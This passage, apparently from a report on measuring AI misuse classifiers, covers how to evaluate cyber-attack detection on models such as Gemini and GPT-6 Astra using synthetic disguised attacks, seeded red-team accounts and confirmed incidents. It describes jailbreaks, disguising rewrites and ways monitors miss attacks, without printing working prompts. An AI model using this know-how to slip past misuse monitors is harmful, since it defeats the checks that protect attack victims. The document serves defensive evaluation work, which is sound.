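A model that disguises an attack can accidentally make it harmless. Suppose a tester has 100 disguised attacks, 20 of which have become harmless. The classifier flags 50 of the 80 that are still harmful and none of the others. Its measured recall depends on how the tester treats the harmless ones:

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
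| Count all 100 as attacks | 50/100 | 50% |
| Remove the 20 harmless cases | 50/80 | 62.5% |
| Count only harmful misses, but divide by all 100 | 1 − 30/100 | 70% |

Removing the harmless cases gives the correct answer. The other two rules are wrong in opposite directions.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a model as a judge to guard against this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The judge compared the answer to each disguised request with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. A disguised request counted as a successful attack only if the classifier failed to flag it and its answer was at least as harmful as the comparison answer.

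This check excludes rewrites that lost their harmful content, but it also excludes harmful requests that the model refused. It therefore measures how often the classifier and the model both failed, not how often the classifier missed an attack. To measure the classifier's recall, a tester could instead give the disguised request to a version of the model without safety training and judge whether the answer is harmful.

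### The Gemini probe study

Kramár and colleagues studied ways to detect cyberattack prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, mainly probes on the model's internal activations. The model computes these activations anyway, so a probe needs far less compute than a second language model. They tested whether probes trained mostly on short prompts still worked on other kinds of input. Google used the findings when it deployed probes on Gemini.

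They used five sets of attacks:

- Short attacks are harmful requests of under 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which security experts selected and labelled.
- Long-context attacks are harmful requests placed before, after or between large collections of code.
- Multi-turn attacks are synthetic conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several messages.
- Known jailbreaks apply existing techniques to the short attacks.
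- Disguised attacks are versions of the short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote to hide their purpose.

There were also four benign sets. Two contained ordinary prompts, either short or padded with code to an average of over 900,000 tokens. The other two contained hard negatives: short security questions labelled by experts, and synthetic conversations that discuss security but never become malicious.

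The researchers divided their data into training, validation and test sets, which shared no prompts. They fitted the probes on the training data and used the validation data to set the threshold. They deliberately made the test data different from both. For example, none of the ordinary short prompts in the validation set were about coding, while all of those in the test set were. The main probes had no training or validation examples of long-context attacks, known jailbreaks or disguised attacks, and only 41 of their training examples were multi-turn attacks.

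Splicing made it easy for training requests to end up in the test data. Of 2,147 long-context attacks, 1,711 contained requests that also appeared in the short training data. The researchers removed those attacks, leaving 436. Had they kept them, about four-fifths of the long-context attacks would have tested whether a probe could recognise a request from its training data when it was surrounded by code.

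To set each threshold, they minimised a weighted average of the error rates on the validation data:

Weighted error = Σ(weight × error rate) / Σ(weights)

The false positive rate on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, the miss rate on attacks 5, and the false positive rate on hard negatives 2. A rise of one percentage point in the false positive rate on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as a rise of ten points in the miss rate on attacks. For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error.

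The table compares three probe designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier. The selected probe is the one the researchers chose for further experiments.

| Test set | Selected probe | Attention probe | Mean-pooled linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short | 8.6% | 10.0% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Long-context | 3.0% | 87.9% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
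| Multi-turn | 26.3% | 35.9% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| Disguised | 42.5% | 43.4% | 47.6% | 20.6% |
| **Benign cases flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary short | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long-context | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Short hard negatives | 6.7% | 10.1% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 11.5% | 3.3% | 8.2% | 19.7% |

The mean-pooled linear probe missed nearly every long-context attack because it averages scores over all the tokens. Suppose each token of a 100-token harmful request scores +5 and each benign token scores −1. The request alone averages +5, but with 900,000 benign tokens around it, the average is almost −1. The selected probe instead calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so benign text outside that window does not dilute the score.

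Relying on the highest score causes more false positives on longer texts, because they contain more benign passages that could score highly. One probe that used the highest-scoring individual tokens caught every long-context attack but flagged 82% of ordinary long-context prompts.

The length of the training examples also mattered. An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight. After the researchers trained one on long contexts, it missed only 1.3% of the long-context attacks, though training cost 22 times as much. The 87.9% miss rate in the table therefore came more from the lack of long training examples than from a limit of the design.

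The results also depend on the weights. An earlier version of the study used a weight of 1 instead of 5 for missed attacks. The selected design then flagged only 0.2% of ordinary short prompts, but it missed 39% of multi-turn attacks and 70% of disguised ones.

If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1.3% of the selected probe's flags would be correct, given its error rates on short prompts. This is a good reason to use the probe as a first stage. The researchers also tested a combination in which Gemini Flash decided the cases where the probe was uncertain. The combination had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone and sent fewer than 10% of the cases to Flash, but the margins of error were wide.

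### Recall depends on who or what made the attacks

Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the disguised attacks by rewriting the short attacks, so the two sets allow a fairly direct comparison. The selected probe caught 91% of the short attacks and 58% of the disguised ones. The probe was the same for both sets, so the drop came from how Gemini rewrote the attacks.

A better generator would probably lower recall further. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, an automated system that improves programs by trial and error, to refine the instructions for disguising attacks, and the share of attacks that succeeded in one attempt rose from 20% to 26%. Because a weak generator can make any classifier look good, a company that reports recall on synthetic attacks needs to describe the generator it used.

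The choice of generator can change which classifier looks better. An early probe designed by AlphaEvolve missed 42% of known jailbreaks, while the selected probe missed 2.4%. On disguised attacks, the early probe did better, missing 28% compared with 42% for the selected probe.

Combining the sets doesn't solve this problem, because overall recall depends on how much weight each set gets. Pooling the paper's 17,108 known jailbreak prompts and 431 disguised attacks would give the selected probe a recall of about 97%, while weighting the two sets equally would give 78%.

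Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors explain part of the poor performance on their data. If 5% of the short attacks were actually permissible and the selected probe correctly did not flag them, they would account for more than half of its 8.6% miss rate. Rewriting requests also copies labelling errors, because the researchers applied a list of jailbreaks to every short attack in the test set. One mislabelled request would produce a wrong label for each jailbreak on the list.

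The smaller test sets make the error rates less certain. The paper lists 320 multi-turn attacks for testing, but its published percentages for multi-turn conversations are consistent with 259 attacks and 61 hard negatives. If those totals are right, the 95% confidence interval is about 21% to 32% for the selected probe's 26% miss rate and about 6% to 22% for its 11.5% false positive rate.

### What went wrong in the DARPA evaluations

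Security researchers had similar problems with synthetic data in the 1990s. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran large tests of intrusion detection systems for DARPA in 1998 and 1999. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes an isolated network that imitated the traffic of an Air Force base. Software simulated programmers, secretaries and managers sending email, browsing websites and logging in to other computers. The laboratory then attacked the network without disrupting real systems, and could share the recorded traffic without exposing anyone's private messages.

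The testers knew which attacks they had launched, but they still had to mark every packet (a small unit of network data) that belonged to each one, and their automatic labels needed extensive correction by hand. In the 1998 test, the best systems detected roughly 80% of attacks that blocked a service or broke in remotely, if the training data had included that type. For new types, they detected fewer than 25%. The laboratory therefore included many new attack types in 1999.

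Realistic benign traffic was harder to produce. McHugh objected in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) that the laboratory had published no evidence that its artificial traffic would cause false alarms at the same rate as real traffic. The simulated base seemed to produce only tens of kilobits per second, while one university building with about 100 workstations averaged 500 kilobits per second. The mix of attacks was also unrealistic. Scans for weaknesses are the most common hostile activity in practice, but they made up only 64 of the 311 attacks, so the overall detection rate was a poor guide to performance on a real network.

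McHugh also criticised the labels. Computers routinely probe one another to find out which services are available. If a tester sends the same kind of probe and labels it an attack, a detector can't separate it from benign traffic. McHugh argued that researchers who use an artificial environment must show that the environment did not affect their results, for example by running a pilot study.

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, tested the data with a detector that should have been useless. It checked a single byte of the packet that opens each connection and raised an alarm if the byte's value had not appeared in training. The best version, which used one byte of the sender's address, detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the original evaluation had detected between 40% and 55%, with up to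 100 false alarms allowed.

Mahoney and Chan then mixed in real traffic from a university server, and the same detector found no attacks. In the simulated training traffic, connections came from only 29 outside addresses, so a new address was a good sign of an attack. The real traffic had 24,924 outside addresses, and new ones kept appearing.

Malicious and benign packets also differed in a counter that goes down as a packet passes through the network. KDnuggets (2007) reports that malicious packets had values of 126 or 253, while almost all benign packets had 127 or 254. Mahoney and Chan thought this was because the laboratory had generated the attacks and the benign traffic on different machines. A detector could therefore score well by recognising which machine sent a packet. Researchers still kept using the data because they had nothing better.

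If one AI model writes all the attacks in a test set and real users write all the benign prompts, a cyber misuse classifier can score well by recognising the model's writing style. Adding more real benign prompts would not remove this clue, so the tester would need to have the model write benign prompts too, or find attacks from other sources.

### Checks on realism

Testers can look for such clues by training a second classifier to tell synthetic cases from real ones. The synthetic and real cases must have the same label, because if the synthetic cases were attacks and the real ones were benign, the second classifier could succeed simply by recognising attacks. Real benign prompts are plentiful, so testers can at least check their synthetic benign prompts this way. If the two groups are the same size, an accuracy close to 50% means the second classifier found no useful difference. High accuracy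 shows that a clue exists, but not that the misuse classifier relies on it.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports a related check on 18 datasets of about 105,000 prompts. The prompts included jailbreaks, other harmful requests, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. A classifier identified the dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Some datasets contained only attacks and others only benign prompts, so recognising the dataset was often enough to label a prompt correctly.

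Testers can measure how much this matters by leaving one source out of training and testing on it. Fomin's classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. The drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points across the four language models tested, and standard methods for making classifiers more general did not eliminate it.

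Unfamiliar kinds of attack in the held-out datasets may have caused part of the drop. To separate this effect from the loss of stylistic clues, a tester could use two generators to write traces from the same list of attacks, then train the classifier on one generator's traces and test it on the other's.

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, found a similar drop with 29 datasets. When they held out whole datasets, AUROC for five probe designs fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92. They also tested the effect of typing mistakes, which synthetic prompts often lack. They made an average of 3.3 small edits to each message, such as changing a letter or a punctuation mark. For a probe that used only the end of the message, recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while AUROC fell only to 0.993. Designs that used more of the message lost less than one percentage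 point of recall.

A model judged that the edited messages kept the same intent in 94.6% of the pairs it checked. If that rate applied to the attacks in the recall test, changed meanings could explain at most 5.4 points of the 12-point drop. The study did not focus on cyberattacks, but any company could easily apply its method by adding ordinary typing mistakes to its synthetic attacks and measuring recall again.

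In OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Astra, an attacker model that had not contributed to the training data wrote half of the prompts in each fixed set. These tests measured Astra's own refusals without the misuse monitor, but the same design would suit a monitor. A company could publish the monitor's recall separately for familiar and unfamiliar generators. If recall is much lower on unfamiliar generators, it may be lower still on real attacks.

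The most direct check is to set several classifiers to the same false positive rate, rank them on synthetic attacks, and see whether the ranking holds on confirmed cases. If it does, synthetic attacks can help a company choose a classifier even if the recall figures are wrong. Kramár and colleagues, Fomin, and David and colleagues did not report such a comparison for confirmed cyberattacks.

A small number of confirmed attacks would limit what a test on them could show. Suppose a company has 20 confirmed attacks, of which classifier A catches 16 and classifier B catches 13. Four are caught only by A and one only by B. If the classifiers were equally good, a split at least this uneven among those five would occur by chance 37.5% of the time. Twenty cases might be enough to show that a classifier with 95% recall on synthetic attacks misses half of the real ones, but they would rarely be enough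 to show which of two similar classifiers is better.

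## Seeded red-team accounts on the live service

A synthetic attack trace can show whether a classifier flags an attack, but not whether the company then acts against the attacker. A company can test both with seeded accounts, which authorised testers run on the live service as an attacker would. It can then count how many of these accounts it catches and how many it misses. No AI company appears to have published recall from such a test, so the best evidence on how the method works in practice comes from airports and computer networks.

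### Running the test

The company first decides what counts as a catch, such as a suspension or the loss of advanced cyber functions within 30 days. A small control team then writes the attack plans and keeps the only list of seeded accounts. The people who review accounts or tune the classifier do not see the list or know when the test will run.

The testers sign up as ordinary customers, without using the company's network or payment cards. Some follow a script, so the company can repeat the attack after an update. Others receive only a goal, such as stealing a file from a particular server, and can rephrase refused requests or open more accounts. All testers attack only systems that they or the company own. Other testers should do legitimate security work from similar accounts, because otherwise a company could get a perfect score by suspending every new customer who asked about security.

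For each account, the control team records whether the company caught it, when, and how far it got through the monitoring system. Suppose 40 attack accounts produce these results in 30 days:

| Stage | Accounts | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flagged at least one message | 38 | 95% |
| Account reached a reviewer | 35 | 87.5% |
| Reviewer judged the account malicious | 32 | 80% |
| Company restricted or suspended the account | 31 | 77.5% |

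A test of the classifier alone would have measured recall of 95%. The seeded test also shows that three flagged accounts never reached a reviewer, reviewers cleared three more, and the company failed to act against one that a reviewer had judged malicious.

Recall also depends on how long detection takes. If the company caught 10 of 40 seeded accounts on the first day and 22 by the end of the first week, recall was 25% after a day and 55% after a week. For an attacker who needs only a day, the 25% figure applies. A test set cannot measure the effect of delay because it has no queue of waiting cases.

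Seeded accounts can also test whether the company links related conversations, which a set of separate conversations can't show. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. Testers can split an attack in the same way and see whether the company connects the pieces, but they should count all the accounts used in one attack as a single case.

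### How much 40 accounts can show

With 31 of 40 accounts caught, the estimated recall is 77.5%. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval that works well for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.775, n is 40 and z is 1.96, so the interval runs from about 62% to 88%. A margin of 5 percentage points either way would take roughly 270 accounts.

Forty accounts are also too few to detect most improvements. Suppose the company updates its classifier, repeats the test with 40 new accounts and catches 35. Recall appears to have risen by 10 points, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 6.5 points to a rise of 26.5.

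These calculations treat the accounts as independent, which they are not if a few testers run them all. Suppose five testers ran eight accounts each, and the company caught 8, 8, 7, 6 and 2 of them. The correlation between results for the same tester would be about 0.43. The 40 accounts would then provide about as much information as 40 / (1 + 7 × 0.43), or 10, independent ones, by the same formula as for traces written from one script. The interval would widen to between 47% and 93%. This interval is still rough, because five testers are too few to estimate the correlation well.

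With the same correlation, 20 testers running two accounts each would give an interval of about 59% to 89%. Recruiting more testers is therefore better than giving each one more accounts. The company should also find out what the fifth tester did, since real attackers could learn to do it too.

Testers' results vary widely. In the red-teaming of GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards, OpenAI observed that more skilled groups found universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported none.

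### Finding failures and estimating a rate

That red-teaming took 3,526 hours, but its purpose was to find failures that OpenAI could fix. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, using six sample requests, and made 21 submissions. Six of the submissions worked on all six requests, and 14 worked on at least four. The remaining 2,151 hours went to the policy-coverage exercise.

These numbers are not enough to calculate a detection rate. The testers used earlier models, from GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.2-Codex, with the safety reasoner attached, rather than customer accounts that reviewers might suspend. As in the policy-coverage exercise, OpenAI did not report how many attempts failed. Finding twice as many jailbreaks could have resulted from weaker safeguards, better testers or more time.

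In about 10 hours of manual work on GPT-5.3-Codex, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak that obtained prohibited answers to 77.8% of the requests in a cyber test set, with up to 200 attempts at each. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance was about 0.75%, since 1 − 0.9925^200 is about 0.78. The model and its safeguards could therefore have stopped more than 99% of attempts and still have let through answers to most of the requests. On a live account, the failed attempts might have led to a suspension long before the 200th, which a seeded account could test.

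Four private red-teaming firms found no cyber jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria. They used a testing interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. This feedback makes weaknesses easier to find, so the lack of a serious jailbreak is better evidence that the safeguards resist jailbreaks than the same result from ordinary accounts would be. But it is not evidence about how many attackers OpenAI's account reviewers would catch.

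*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes measuring how long a red team needs to evade a company's safeguards. In the main evaluation, the company tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty instead of actually banning them, because constant bans would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more volatile. A separate red team tries to get around the identity checks on new accounts to help the company set the size of the penalty. This method estimates how much effort an attacker would need, but not what share of real attackers would make that effort.

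### Covert tests at airports

The US Transportation Security Administration sends undercover staff through airport checkpoints with fake weapons and bombs. According to a 2008 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the tests are meant both to identify vulnerabilities and to measure performance. These aims can conflict, because testers who concentrate on suspected weak points will overstate the overall miss rate.

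*TSA Failures Point to Need for Private Airport Security* (Inserra, 2015) cites an ABC News report that undercover agents got through in 67 of 70 tests, a detection rate of 4% (95% interval about 1.5% to 12%). Fortune (2017) reported a failure rate of 80% in a similar investigation. By contrast, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) found that screeners at a European airport detected the item in 79% of 1,184 covert tests.

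The European screeners were not necessarily better, because the tests may have differed in difficulty. Good Morning America quotes a TSA official who wrote in 2013 that testers often made covert tests "as difficult as possible". John Pistole, then head of the TSA, called the testers "super terrorists" because they knew the agency's procedures. At the European airport, Buser and colleagues found that the odds of detection in the most complex tests were about one-eighth of those in the simplest, after adjusting for item type and other factors.

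An AI company's employees might know which requests the classifier flags, and so evade it more easily than most criminals could. But they could also be less capable than the attackers who matter most. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for AI developers, warns that organisations may be unable to reproduce an attacker's resources, time, infrastructure or specialist knowledge. Recall measured on seeded accounts could therefore underestimate or overestimate recall on real attacks. A company can make its results easier to interpret by publishing recall separately for insiders, hired security professionals and testers with little experience.

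### When reviewers recognise the tests

Many airports also insert pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons into images of real passengers' bags, a technique called threat image projection. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it had inserted one. The technique produces far more data than covert tests. Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 inserted images, seen by 728 screeners over four years.

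Some of the images are recognizable as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them. After correction for how the researchers chose the sample, 34% of images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats inserted among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inserted into bags.

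Such clues may help explain why screeners detected inserted images more often than real items in covert tests. Still, a screener whose hit rate on inserted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. Inserted images can therefore help an airport compare screeners, even though the hit rate overstates the share of real weapons they would find.

Comparing individual screeners takes many tests. To reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in screeners' scores reflected real differences between them, the airport needed an average of 125 test images per screener over six months. A reliability of 0.9 took 481 images. An AI company with 40 seeded accounts could estimate how well its whole review process works, but it couldn't tell which reviewers perform well.

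Reviewers might recognise seeded accounts because several new accounts attack the same server, or because the testers never use the model for anything else. A company can check by mixing the seeded accounts it caught with other suspended accounts and asking reviewers to pick out the seeded ones. If the reviewers do no better than chance, they probably did not recognise the seeded accounts during the test.

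Test results can also improve because the test has become familiar. The European screeners' hit rate rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had seen the same images before, although the airport had replaced at least 10% of the images each year. A classifier has a similar problem if conversations from seeded accounts enter its training data, because the next version may catch the same script without being any better at catching other attacks. The control team needs to remove these conversations before training and regularly replace its scripts.

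Frequent tests may improve the performance they measure. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and airports insert threat images partly to counteract this. At the European airport, 2.9% of bags contained one. If an AI company inserted attacks into its review queue at a similar rate, its reviewers might be more alert than they would be without the tests, and the measured recall would then apply only while the tests continued.

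### Seeded attacks in network data

Network security researchers rely heavily on data from red-team exercises. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cyber-Security Events* contains about 1.65 billion events from 58 days of activity on the laboratory's internal network, which had 12,425 users. A separate file lists a red team's logins, which researchers may use as ground truth.

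In *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, Larroche (2026) examined how researchers had used this file to test systems that detect an intruder moving from one computer to another. The file marks 702 malicious logins among about 370 million. All 702 belong to a single simulated intrusion, and almost all come from one computer. A detector that finds 351 of them has a recall of 50% for logins, but it has also found the only intrusion in the data, so its recall does not mean it would miss half of all intrusions.

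In several studies, researchers made the test easier by using what they knew about the red team. The intruders logged in with an older Windows method called NTLM, so the researchers removed every login that used another method. This discarded many harmless events that a detector would have to handle in real use. Larroche instead included all remote logins and tested on a longer period. For a detector called Argus, average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall) fell from a published 32% to 0.09%, while AUROC fell only from 99.8% to 98.4%.

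Knowing that an account is malicious also does not establish that everything done with it is malicious. In another exercise, run by DARPA, the red team's report listed the computers it had broken into but did not label individual network connections. Researchers who counted every connection from those computers as malicious got about 25,000. Larroche traced only 1,359 connections to documented attacks. A tester on an AI service may similarly ask for a recipe between two requests for malware, so someone still has to label the prompts even though the seeded account's own label is reliable.

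Researchers at Dropbox took more care to keep the test independent of the detector. For *Hopper* (2021), the company's red team attacked its network from a randomly chosen volunteer employee's laptop. The only restriction was that the red team had to move between computers by logging in. The researchers did not look at the red team's data until they had fixed the detector's design and settings. The detector caught the attack, but one success out of one is consistent with a true recall as low as 2.5%. The researchers also simulated attacks from 50 randomly chosen employees' accounts, which gave them more cases but raised the usual doubts about synthetic data.

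### Why seeded accounts do not give precision

The count of 702 malicious logins at Los Alamos depends on how active the red team was, so it does not measure how common real intrusions are. *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cybersecurity Events*, a description of the data by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, notes that the data may also contain real compromises that nobody has confirmed. A detector's alert on one of these would be counted as a false positive.

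An AI company has the same problem because it decides how many seeded accounts to create, so their number doesn't show how many real attackers it has. Suppose the seeded test gives a recall of 77.5%, and the company somehow knows that its false positive rate is 0.1%. Precision would be about 7% if one account in 10,000 were malicious and 44% if one in 1,000 were. Counting the 31 seeded accounts it caught as true positives would make precision look higher than it is for customers' accounts.

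The benign accounts in the test do not solve this. If the company ran 40 of them and flagged none, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 7%, and most flags would be wrong even at a far lower rate. Even the airport study had no usable data on false alarms, because the system recorded only how many ordinary bags screeners had rejected, and many of those contained too much liquid or an electronic device the passenger should have taken out.

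### Authorisation and safety limits

Outside researchers need the company's written permission before they open test accounts. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, warns in *Red Teaming* that unapproved tests may lead to a ban from its whole platform. OpenAI forbids unauthorised or harmful cyber activity even if the user describes it as testing. Someone at the company also has to keep the test secret from the reviewers.

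A tester who attacks a server with its owner's consent is doing legitimate work. If a reviewer discovers that the account holder owns the server and clears the account, the test will record a miss even though the reviewer was right. The control team can avoid this by setting up a fictional business with its own website and registration details, so that the reviewer sees the same evidence as in a real attack. The team also needs permission from any cloud provider that hosts the server.

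Red teams cannot legally use some methods that a real attacker might, such as passing an identity check with stolen documents or running the attack from a stranger's hacked computer. Recall measured on seeded accounts therefore leaves out some of the attackers who work hardest to avoid being caught, and it probably overstates how many of them the classifier catches. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* suggests relying on expert judgement for strategies that are illegal to test.

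A tester may also get something dangerous from the model, such as a working exploit for an unknown flaw in widely used software. The plan should specify when the tester must stop, who may see the exploit and how to warn the software's maintainers. At least one member of the control team must be available throughout the test, in case a reviewer decides to report a seeded account to the police or share its details with other companies. The control team should then prevent this and record the account as caught.

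## Cases confirmed by investigations, bans and takedowns

Confirmed cases include some attackers who use methods that red teams can't legally use. The evidence that confirms a case comes from outside the classifier, but its strength varies greatly.

### Grades of confirmation

To confirm a case, a company needs to know both that an attack took place or was under way and that a particular account served it. Most kinds of evidence are better at showing one than the other. This table runs roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

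| Evidence | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Account ban | The company decided that the account broke its rules | The decision may rest only on the classifier's flag |
| Investigator's finding | Someone looked at the account's activity as a whole, including its targets and tools | The investigator may have only the company's own logs |
| Matching infrastructure or malware | A server, email address or piece of code ties the account to an attack seen elsewhere | Attackers share tools and hijack other people's servers |
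| Victim's report | An attack happened outside the AI service | The victim seldom knows which AI account helped, if any did |
| Seizure or prosecution | Police may obtain the attacker's own devices and records | It is slow and reaches few attackers |

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a series of case studies, includes both strong and weak matches between accounts and known attackers. In one case, OpenAI banned accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups already described by the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity. Some of the users' code resembled malware that the two firms had found, and the email address behind at least one account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. Unrelated people rarely share an email address, so the address is good evidence that the account belonged to an attacker.

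The evidence was weaker for a group of Korean-language accounts. OpenAI found overlaps with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that another firm, Trellix, had reported. But OpenAI could not independently establish who ran the accounts, and it found no evidence that the malware in that campaign came from its models. Many of the requests were dual use. A tester who labels these accounts malicious therefore relies more on OpenAI's judgement than in the first case.

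In a third case, OpenAI linked accounts to Russian-speaking criminals who had posted evidence of their activities on Telegram. Such posts can help confirm misuse, but attackers sometimes exaggerate. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes propagandists who asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even ones they had no part in.

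### Why a ban can be circular evidence

Suppose the hypothetical service automatically bans all 1,080 accounts that its classifier flags, then uses the bans as reference labels. These labels count every flagged account as malicious and every unflagged one as benign, so measured precision and recall are both 100%, even though 1,000 of the banned accounts are innocent and 20 attackers are still active.

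Human review makes a ban better evidence of misuse only if the reviewer finds evidence the classifier didn't have, such as the account's server address in a victim's logs. A reviewer who reads the flagged transcript and agrees with the classifier may be repeating its mistake. For each ban, the company therefore needs to record what first drew attention to the account and what evidence the decision was based on.

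The number of bans is a poor measure of accuracy too. If the service lowered its threshold and wrongly flagged 3,000 accounts instead of 1,000, its bans would nearly triple without stopping any more attackers. Companies also count different things. By October 2025, OpenAI (2025) had reported disrupting over 40 networks since February 2024, but some of these ran scams or spread propaganda, and one network can contain many accounts.

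### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards found some of the accounts and investigators found others, but the analysis doesn't give the number for each, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of the bans are independent of its classifiers.

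Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes the 832 accounts as a subset of those banned. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to match the users' activity to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack techniques. The selection probably favours attackers who got further, because an account that a classifier stops after one message leaves little activity to match.

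They also gave each account a risk score based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The score adds these parts together, so an account can score highly even if nobody has identified a victim. The score also draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so if a tester used high scores to pick out "serious attackers" and then measured how many the same classifiers caught, the result would be partly circular.

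Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% to 56%. A change in detection alone could produce this rise. Suppose each half-year had 1,000 attackers of at least medium risk and 2,000 of low risk. If Anthropic found 20% of each group in the first half, 33% of the accounts it found would be in the riskier group. If it found 51% of the riskier group and 20% of the low-risk group in the second half, the share would be 56%, with no change in the attackers. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but report that more users also asked for help inside networks they had already entered.

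### Two cases from Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". None of the cyber cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, so they can't be used to measure how well the classifiers on those models work. Finding no attackers on Fable could mean that the safeguards kept them out, or that Anthropic missed them.

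In one case, a Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, many in Ukraine. Anthropic's investigators reconstructed the group's plans, tools and targets from its use of Claude. Their attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. In July 2026, Microsoft had also described the method the group used to reach hotel guests through compromised Wi-Fi services.

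The Microsoft report is outside evidence that someone was using this method against real people. However, a shared method is a weaker match than a shared server, because other groups may copy the method. The match is also weaker evidence if either company learned of the method from the other, and Anthropic shares intelligence with industry partners.

The other case involves suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. A victim can compare published data with its own records, which makes the theft easier to confirm than espionage that leaves no public trace. Anthropic banned the accounts and contacted victims, authorities and industry partners. Some details are less certain. For example, the attackers said they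 could control electric-vehicle chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but Anthropic presents this only as their claim.

Anthropic doesn't explain what first led it to either group. Its *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources as possible starting points. The ShinyHunters case is a success for a classifier if the classifier found the accounts, but may be a miss if a victim's complaint exposed them. In the same September report, Anthropic does give this information for a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, which it first identified after a tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner. The reports would be far more useful for estimating recall if Anthropic included this information for every cyber case.

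### Cases seen from the victim's side

Google has an advantage in confirming misuse because it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for the organisations affected. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on both Mandiant's investigations and activity seen in Gemini. According to TechInformed, Google has found direct and indirect links between misuse of Gemini and attacks elsewhere.

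Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes several cases from Google's September report. Mandiant found one while investigating a compromised cloud system. An attacker had used an AI coding chatbot from that system to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. Google found another case through an exposed server that held more than 23,800 stolen secrets. In a third, a Chinese espionage group used Gemini to design an automated attack system, and Google disabled the group's assets while the group was still trying to build it.

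These cases would give a tester different labels. The first two provide strong evidence of theft but may not identify an AI account. The third identifies activity on Gemini but has no victim. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google's November edition links one automated attack tool to activity against French websites. That link does not connect an account to a victim.

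Attackers also switch between models. One group in the September report could send its requests to Claude, Gemini or Codex, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use several models at different stages. A company might therefore see only a harmless-looking part of an attack that another company can confirm. If the first company adds the case to its test set, it should decide whether the part it saw contained enough evidence for any classifier to flag.

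### Replaying a known incident

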